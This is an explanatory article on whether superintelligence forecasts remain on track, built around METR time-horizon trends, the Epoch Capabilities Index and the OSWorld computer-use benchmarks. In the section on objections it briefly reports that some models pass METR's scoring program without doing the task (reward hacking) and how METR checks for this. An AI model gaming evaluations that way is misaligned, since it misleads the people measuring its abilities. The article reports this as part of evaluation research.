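# Is superintelligence in the 2030s still on track? Forecasts, the lag in computer use, and possible bottlenecks

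## What is being forecast, and what counts as being on track

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the most widely reported forecasts of when it might be built come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human abilities.

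An older term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but a forecast date for AGI is of little use without the exact definition behind it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that beat people at every task without human help, and 2116 for machines that could take over every job completely. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French organisation SaferAI, also thinks the term has become less useful. He told the Guardian, as relayed in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, that it made sense when AI systems played chess or Go and little else, but that it means less now that systems are already fairly general.

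### The milestones on the way

The AI Futures Project has mostly dropped the term AGI and forecasts a sequence of narrower milestones. The sequence starts inside an AI company because of recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems that can do AI research would build better AI systems, which would then do the same.

The first milestone is the automated coder (AC). *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines a leading AI company as having one once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The formal definition in the model also limits the coders to 5% of the company's computing power, which excludes systems that need too much computing power to be practical.

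AI research involves writing code, but also deciding which experiments are worth running and working out what the results mean, a skill that forecasters call research taste. An automated coder lets a company set up experiments faster, but doesn't help it choose better ones or give it more chips to run them on. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has research taste as well. A company with one would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The definition covers only AI research, so a SAR could still be poor at most other things.

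The first broad milestone is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a concrete test, the AI Futures Project imagines placing the system in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system qualifies if it could then fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

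The last milestone, superintelligence, requires an AI to outperform the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, measured in standard deviations. The median professional is hypothetical: the middle performer if everyone who takes the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained for the job. Nobody could cleanly test whether an AI meets this standard, and the forecasters themselves call their model's translation from research ability to general ability very rough. This roughness matters because a lasting weakness in ordinary office work would show up at the same step, between a superhuman researcher and an AI that is good at everything.

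Forecasters usually call the time until the early milestones the "timeline" and the time from there to superintelligence the "takeoff". *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, covers only the timeline. Its date of about 2032 is for automated AI research, not superintelligence, and forecasters disagree about how much later superintelligence would follow. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the takeoff sometimes lasts months and sometimes stalls until the company gets more computing power. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the later milestones to follow quickly once AI can do the research. He also points out that people use "timelines" for other events, such as the first large effects in the physical world, or the moment after which human decisions no longer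 change the outcome.

### Agents, computer use and uneven progress

An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions with tools and reacting to the results. A chatbot asked about a faulty program gives advice, whereas an agent opens the files, changes a line, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again.

Computer use is a kind of agent work in which a model operates ordinary software as a person does, by reading the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. To file an expense claim for a train ticket, for example, the model has to find the right page of the company's web form, choose a category from a drop-down menu, attach the receipt, correct the date if the form rejects it, and submit the claim only once. A model that can write a good essay on accounting may still go wrong at the drop-down menu, which a new clerk would find easy. Agents that write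 software can mostly avoid this sort of work because they act through typed commands and seldom need a mouse.

Forecasters call AI progress uneven, or "jagged", when systems are strong at some tasks but weak at others that people find no harder. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* describes systems that perform cognitive tasks but struggle with basic reasoning, long-term planning or acting on their own.

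In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin gives an account of how this unevenness affected forecasts. He says AI companies made large gains by training models on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and many people in the industry hoped the skill would spread to messier work. By his account, it became clear during 2025 that it had not. Models got much better at mathematics, logic and coding, but still could not book a flight or successfully organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had moved his own expectations later, because such spillover had been one plausible path to very rapid gains. Wiblin added, in January 2026, that many people thought newer agents were already changing this. If so, he said, it was because Anthropic had trained its models directly on that kind of work.

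### The claim under test

In January 2026 The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the AI Futures Project had revised its date for superintelligence to 2034. In the Guardian's coverage, relayed by Antena 3, the risk expert Malcolm Murray said that many others had moved their dates later over the past year as they realised how uneven AI performance is, and that a scenario like *AI 2027* would require AI with far more real-world practical skills. Readers could easily conclude that superintelligence was due in about 2034 and that AI agents' weak practical skills were a reason to expect it even later.

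The two halves of that claim are less connected than the coverage suggested. The AI Futures Project attributed its later date mainly to repairs in its own model, especially in how it represented the speed-up from AI that helps with AI research, and said these repairs had changed its views more than any new evidence about AI had. The later date was therefore mostly not a finding about agents, and the revised forecast leaves open whether agents should change the date.

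### How to test a date

A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, not a prediction that it will happen in that year. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gave a median of mid-2032 for the automated coder, with a 10% chance of its arriving by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. This range extends five years before the median and more than fifty after it, so arrival in 2029 or 2050 should not greatly surprise someone who holds that view.

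When a forecast has such a long tail of late dates, the most likely year (the mode) tends to fall earlier than the median. The AI Futures Project explained in a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its medians were somewhat later even at the time. Newspapers had compared 2027 with a different statistic, the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median, and this accounts for part of the apparent delay. Several newspapers, including The Independent, had also mistaken the default display on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, when it used Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's own figure was "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty.

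A forecast is on track if the developments it implies should have happened by now have come at about the expected pace. We have to judge it this way because no single year before the event can prove or refute a spread of dates. Progress can also be faster than forecast, not just slower. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from a METR assessment of Anthropic that the use of AI was speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of under 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If they are right, a forecast of 2034 was too late. However, they say METR's report was the biggest single influence on the change,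 which is a lot to base on one assessment. Mowshowitz, who agrees with the general direction, still puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Whether progress is on track also depends on the measure, since a trend can hold on one measure and fail on another. Much forecasting rests on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Even if the horizon keeps growing exactly on trend, a forecaster still has to say how long a horizon amounts to an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this is unclear, and that any finite horizon might not be enough. The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. METR notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing one input, which governs whether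 each further doubling of the horizon gets easier, can move the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

The research institute Epoch AI points out in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that someone can expect human-level machines to arrive late without expecting slower gains on benchmarks. They might believe, for instance, that AI will keep beating mathematics tests but that these tests leave out most of what a job involves. Forecasters who expected human-level machines before 2030 did, however, tend to predict higher scores.

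For their November dates, Lifland and his co-authors assume there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown, and many other forecasts rest on the same assumption. Yet the AI Futures Project is campaigning for a slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more transparency from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries. If governments followed that advice and superintelligence came in 2040, a forecast of 2034 would have missed the date but might still have been right about the technology.

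The AI systems that get built could also fit the definition poorly. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) distinguishes the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. He thinks the best sceptical arguments don't refute the direction, and show at most that self-improvement will be slower, and superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, than proponents expect. If a system beat every human expert at science but still made mistakes on expense claims, people would argue at length about whether it met the "virtually all" part of the definition.

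### Two ways the lag could matter

Computer use could affect when superintelligence arrives in two ways. The first is through AI research: weakness at operating ordinary software may slow the automation of that research, and so delay the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher. The effect may be small if an AI system doing research can do nearly everything it needs through code and text.

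The other route concerns breadth, and whether the lag in computer use shows that broad competence will come late. TED-AI has to be able to take over 95% of remote jobs, and a great many of those consist largely of working in ordinary software. The lag might therefore delay TED-AI even if it doesn't delay the research milestones. Whether the delay would be long depends on how quickly automated researchers, once they existed, could remove the weakness.

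The evidence on both runs from measurement to judgement. Trend lines in language, mathematics and software come first, because most published dates start from them, along with tests of computer use, which show whether the lag is real and whether it is closing. Trials and field studies then compare test scores with what people get done at work, and measurements inside AI companies bear most directly on the first route. Theoretical arguments about bottlenecks come next, covering steps that cannot speed up as fast as the rest and so limit overall progress. Forecasting models then use all this to estimate dates. Surveys and forecasting platforms come last, because they collect the judgement of many people and leave a record to check it against.

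## Trend lines in language, mathematics and software tasks

METR's best-known chart plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores are hard to relate to the work people do. A score of 70% on a coding test doesn't show what work a model could do, whereas most people have some idea of what a four-hour task involves.

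### How METR measures a horizon

To measure how long each task takes people, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's regularly updated results page, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

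The tasks in the original set ranged from one second to 16 hours. METR wants each task to be a single piece of work that is hard to divide, such as debugging a complex system in which every fix exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore don't count as a thousand-hour task.

Next, METR gives the model tools, sets it to work as an agent and runs it six times on every task, which makes about a thousand runs. A program scores each run. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

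p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, a is higher for more capable models, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve crosses 50% where log₂ t = a/b, and that value of t is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/b), so a model whose success falls off gently can have a long 50% horizon and a very short 80% one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is an example: in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, its horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%.

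A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. When METR tested GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of about that length, the model succeeded every time on roughly a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

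### The series so far

The figures below for models up to Claude Opus 4.6 are rounded. Most come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The Claude Opus 4.5 figure comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
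| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work-week |

METR changed its tasks twice during this period, so the rows are not strictly one series. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

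The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have been faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and calculated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old tasks, so the faster figure depends considerably on the choice of tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older ones by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress at the recent pace. METR was more concerned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices of this kind as models came close to completing the whole task set.

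The newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November and which uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work-week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This fits the faster trend. Starting from 12 hours in February, doubling every four months gives 40 hours in September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, while doubling every seven months gives only 24. The match is probably less exact than it looks, because "about a work-week" is a rounded figure from a different set of tasks.

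In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. By early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative, and the November figure is at the top of her range with a month of the year left.

In April, Lee doubted that anyone could tell whether the acceleration was real. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and there were few harder ones it could fail. But the rounded figures support some acceleration even at the bottom of that interval. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, doubling every 6.3 months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled every 3.4 months using the 12-hour estimate, or every 4.7 months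 using the bottom of the interval.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a different problem with METR's chart, whose curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This seems to make the rapid growth more impressive, because most of the easy stretch fell between GPT-4 and o1, when horizons grew relatively slowly, and the faster growth came afterwards, on harder tasks.

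### Extending the line to a work-year

Extending the trend means counting the doublings between today's horizon and a target, then multiplying by the doubling time. A work-year of 2,000 hours is about 167 times Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, or about 7.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, the trend reaches a work-year 30 months after February 2026, in mid-2028. At seven months per doubling, it takes 52 months, until mid-2030.

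The table changes one assumption at a time. The second row starts from 4 hours, the 80% horizon that Naam gives for Claude Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

| Assumption | Doublings needed | First doubling takes 4 months | First doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success, constant doubling time | 7.4 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| 80% success, constant doubling time | 9.0 | early 2029 | mid-2031 |
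| 50% success, each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 7.4 | late 2027 | spring 2029 |
| 50% success, each doubling 10% slower than the last | 7.4 | mid-2029 | early 2032 |

Uncertainty about the starting point matters less than uncertainty about the doubling time. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the faster pace, with a doubling every four months, that range puts the first date between autumn 2027 and the end of 2028, a spread of about 15 months. A doubling time of seven months instead of four delays the date by nearly two years.

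The third row is an example of faster-than-exponential growth, which forecasters expect if longer tasks need few skills that shorter ones don't, or if AI speeds up its own development. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029. An infinite horizon can represent a system that manages projects of any length about as well as people do, at which point the measure is no longer useful.

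METR tested which curve best fits the trend, using only models released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which also becomes infinite at a finite date. METR also rejects the S-shaped curve that many sceptics expect, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The data so far therefore cannot rule out a ceiling or show where it would be.

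In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Another user replied that this was strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, which required 4 hours by the end of the year. The reply looked right at the end of the year, when Claude Opus 4.5 was at 27 minutes. But Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours in early 2026, only some months later than the curve required. Such a large change within months is a good reason not to judge the curve by any one model.

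### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons come from one organisation and mostly from software tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, so progress can still be measured after models reach the top of any one benchmark. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, found that the best score had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Later estimates are similar. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index.

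Naam passes on a rule of thumb that, among the models METR measured, each doubling of the 80% horizon went with a gain of about five ECI points. By that rule, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, and the slope before April 2024, about 8 points a year, is a doubling every 7.6 months. These are close to the two rates on METR's chart, so the speed-up there is less likely to come only from METR's choice of tasks.

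The index also bears on whether doublings keep getting quicker. On public models, its growth sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since, which looks more like a single change of pace than continuing acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone could support the argument that the pace has not changed apart from one jump at Claude Mythos Preview. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models on the company's own version of the index rule that argument out.

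The speed-up may also be narrower than a general index suggests. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics. Work in these fields is easy to check, and AI companies have targeted them in training. Epoch AI did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models work without external tools. It had only about a year of earlier results on that test, too little to detect a change with much confidence, but the result is what one would expect if training on checkable work caused the speed-up.

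Scores on puzzle tests have risen even faster. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, measures how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar, abstract environments. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness OpenAI designed. The lower score is fairer to compare with March, and it is a rise of about 62 points in six months. The other 37 points came from the software around the model, and the foundation notes that closed puzzles are a poor guide to open-ended, real-world problems.

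Another trend concerns the length of tasks that a model can do without writing out its reasoning first. These time horizons are much shorter than METR's, which are measured differently. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had expected such horizons to reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade. The new estimate is rough because their tasks were almost too easy for the model, but even its lower bound of 8 minutes exceeds the 7 minutes they had expected models to pass by 2028.

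### Objections to the lines, and the case for using them

METR has few long tasks, and only 5 of the 31 in its January set had measured human completion times. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the human sample as a whole is far too small and biased towards METR's own peers. If so, METR's time-horizon estimates could be quite inaccurate.

The doubling time should be less affected, because an error that makes every task look twice as long raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the entire calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much more sensitive. A consistent error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about five months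 of progress at the faster pace. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

Cheating is harder to correct for statistically. Some models find ways to pass the scoring program without doing the task, which METR calls reward hacking. METR checks for this with language models, keyword searches and human reviewers, and changes a run's score when it thinks it should. Because there are few long tasks, a handful of these decisions can change a leading model's horizon considerably. Applying the same rule to every model would protect the trend only if all models cheated about equally often, and there is no particular reason to think they do.

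Witkin also complains that the tasks are too clean. They can all be scored by a program, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. METR lists these limitations itself and agrees that they matter: agents do worse on messier tasks, and their success drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. But METR defends the slope of the trend. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) and later summary report similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels. If the measured level is too high by a constant factor, the forecast date is delayed by a fixed number of doublings.

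Naam thinks the factor isn't constant. From figures published by Google and OpenAI, he estimates that on real work inside those companies, models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 to 41 times longer. If that gap stayed constant, it would equal about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace and three years at the slower one. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap has been widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

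The rest of OpenAI's data seems to support the trend more. In *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. They did better on tasks twice as long, which implies more than one doubling in seven months. Both findings could be true if agents are learning to finish more long tasks while staying unreliable on short ones. In that case, the answer depends on how much reliability automated research needs. A company that can run an agent several times and discard the failures needs less than one that can't. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they give to agents.

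The November update included some work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in his review, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writing that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

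This objection is more worrying than the one about untidy tasks, because choosing what to investigate is part of what separates a superhuman AI researcher from an automated coder. Someone who trusts the trend can reply that models were once hopeless at software too, but scores of zero don't show how fast an ability is improving. Until some models succeed at designing evaluations, nobody can say whether that ability is two doublings behind or ten, and we can't infer the answer from the software trend.

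As long as some finite time horizon is enough for an automated coder, exponential growth limits how much disagreement about its length changes the forecast. A tenfold disagreement shifts the date by 3.3 doublings, about 13 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower. The same shift would account for the difference between newcomers and experts. METR's people were new to each task, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be as much as ten times quicker, so a "work-year" on the chart could be five weeks' work for someone who knows the project.

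## Tests of computer use

An agent can do most of the tasks behind METR's trend lines through typed commands, so a long horizon on them doesn't show that the agent could file the expense claim described earlier. Researchers test that ability separately by giving the agent a task to finish on a desktop with ordinary programs. On OSWorld, the best-known of these tests, top scores rose from 12% in 2024 to about 90% in 2026. On its longer successor, the best agents still leave more than half of the tasks unfinished.

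### How an agent operates a computer

A computer-use agent works in a loop. Neowin's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model outperforms leading alternatives on multiple AI benchmarks* describes Google's version, in which a program sends the model the user's request, a screenshot and a history of recent actions. The model analyzes the screenshot and replies with an action, such as a click at a certain position or text to type. The program carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model.

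Suppose the first screenshot shows a blank expense form. The model finds the category menu and returns a click 640 pixels from the left and 410 from the top. The next screenshot shows the open menu, with "Rail travel" just below "Air travel". The model clicks "Rail travel", and the third screenshot should show the form with that category filled in. The model has used two steps and hasn't yet looked for the receipt.

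The model may misread the screen or click a few pixels too high, and select air travel by mistake. It may lose track of something it saw earlier, such as the ticket price in an email it closed forty steps ago. It may also fail to correct an error, treating a field as done and moving on even though the form now shows the wrong category.

Inaccurate mouse clicks used to be a large part of the problem. METR cites a finding from the OSWorld paper that they caused 75% of the failures examined. Models have since become much more precise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right item on a crowded professional screen, compared with 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

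### How small errors add up

Small gains in reliability per step can greatly increase an agent's chance of completing a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent and never repaired, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. For a 50-step task, that chance is about 36% if the agent is 98% reliable per step and 78% if it is 99.5% reliable.

The assumption that one mistake ruins the task no longer holds if the agent can repair its mistakes. If the agent makes an error with probability e at each step but notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the chance of success over n steps is roughly (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ. With the same 2% error rate, repairing half the errors raises success over 50 steps from 36% to 61%, and repairing four in five raises it to 82%. The formula leaves out the extra steps that repairs take, and some errors, such as submitting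 the same claim twice, cannot be repaired.

Errors are probably not independent either. An agent that misunderstands a menu will tend to misuse it every time, while on a familiar program it may make no mistakes. If the error rate per step were zero on half the tasks and 4% on the other half, the average would still be 2%, but the agent would complete about 56% of 50-step tasks.

METR notes the philosopher Toby Ord's related point that multiplying the chances of success over many steps makes success fall exponentially with task length, not along the logistic curve METR fits. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio is below a tenth, based on the figures in the previous section. Those figures are for software tasks, but they suggest that agents fail some short tasks for reasons other than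 accumulated small errors.

### OSWorld and the climb past the human baseline

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released OSWorld in April 2024. The test has 369 tasks, though most evaluations leave out eight that need Google Drive. The agent gets a virtual computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and an instruction, such as duplicating the last two slides of an open presentation. When it stops, a program checks whether the computer is in the required state. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, and the agent passes those by recognising this. In the lab's paper, *OSWorld*, college students completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of about two minutes per task, and the best model completed 12.24%.

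*AI 2027* predicted that agents would reach 65% by mid-2025. Epoch AI put the best systems at a little over 40% that year and the median time people took per task at 112 seconds. According to AIGazine, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 61% by October, so the prediction was too early by months, not years. In 2026, LLM Stats listed GPT-5.4 at 75.0%, above the human baseline. Later scores come from the comparison in R&D World (2026) and from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results.

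| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model at launch | 12.2% |
| Mid-2025 | Best systems | just over 40% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 61% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 85.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |

In July 2025, while scores were rising, XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, which revised most of the test's instructions and scoring programs. The lab has kept editing tasks since. Some of the rise may therefore come from repairs to tasks that had been unfairly difficult or impossible. The human baseline of 72% comes from the original tasks, so people might score higher on the current ones.

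### What the scores measure

Epoch AI inspected every OSWorld task and found that the test requires less use of the mouse than its name suggests. An agent can complete about 15% of the tasks with a terminal alone, and for another 30% it can replace much of the clicking with short Python scripts. For instance, an agent asked to fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet can write a script that edits the file. OSWorld gives full marks for this because it checks only the final state.

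This makes the mid-2025 scores hard to interpret. A model could in principle have scored 40% without doing any of the tasks that depend on the graphical interface. But even if Claude Fable 5 solved all of the scriptable 45%, it must have solved about three quarters of the other tasks to score 86%. Yutori lists this score among runs with no separate channel for code, though the model could still have used scripts, since Epoch AI saw models without code tools install spreadsheet packages.

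Most of the tasks are also simple. The median task needs only six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and only 5% need more than 50. Epoch AI often found the instructions harder to understand than to carry out. One task is to align a text box to the right, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this was fair. The reviewers found serious errors in about 10% of tasks. If those errors are still there, a score of 90% is close to the highest an agent could legitimately get, and differences between the leading systems' scores mean little.

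*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) tests whether agents complete the intermediate steps of a task. It divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models, checked against human annotations, to judge whether an agent meets each one. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, and Dong still finds misplaced clicks and actions that serve no subgoal. Some of the difference could come from agents that reach the right result by an unexpected route, which isn't necessarily a weakness.

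### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) is designed to test whole pieces of work. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as tasks on the original test. In one, the agent must submit an expense claim through an old company portal. To do this, it has to read a guide to the account codes, match receipts in an email inbox with charges in a bank account, and find missing employee details in an earlier report. A new email can arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence conflicts, the agent should ask the user, who is played by another language model.

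Each workflow gets two scores. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint met, and full completion requires meeting all of them, about 27 per task. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a partial score of 54.8% but only 20.6% full completion. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0%, and raising its limit from 150 steps to 500 made no difference.

Longer tasks explain much of the fall in scores from the original test. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, used 318 steps per task on average and completed 13.9% of tasks. By the simple formula above, that implies 99.4% reliability per step. An agent with the same reliability would complete about 83% of 30-step tasks, and leading agents score 79% to 83% on the original OSWorld, where they take about 30 steps.

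But the formula overestimates success on the shorter tasks in OSWorld 2.0. If steps rise in proportion to human time, a 45-minute task takes about 150 steps, and an agent that is 99.4% reliable at each step should complete about 40% of such tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes. The new tasks seem harder for agents for reasons besides their length.

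Yuan and colleagues attribute most failures to losing track of the task, not to poor clicking or coding. Agents dropped constraints, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. They did worst on tasks that depended on unstated facts they had to work out or keep up to date. One agent noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk.

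Every model also spent less than 7% of its activity on noticing and repairing errors, which, based on the earlier arithmetic, probably lowers its chance of finishing a workflow. Making few errors can't be the main explanation for the low figure, because most workflows were left unfinished.

### Why 72.6% is not three and a half times 20.6%

In September 2026 OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, so it should be compared with 54.8%, not with the 20.6% from June. OpenAI also used a later release of the test, from August, and only the tasks that work without internet access.

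The type of score matters more than the choice of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol got a partial score of 65.7% on OpenAI's subset and 62.7% in a separate run by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the test. In the Snorkel AI run, it fully completed 27.3% of the tasks. The results below come from Yuan and colleagues, the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* and the tracker Steel.dev, which also collects the companies' own figures.

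| System | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yuan and colleagues | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
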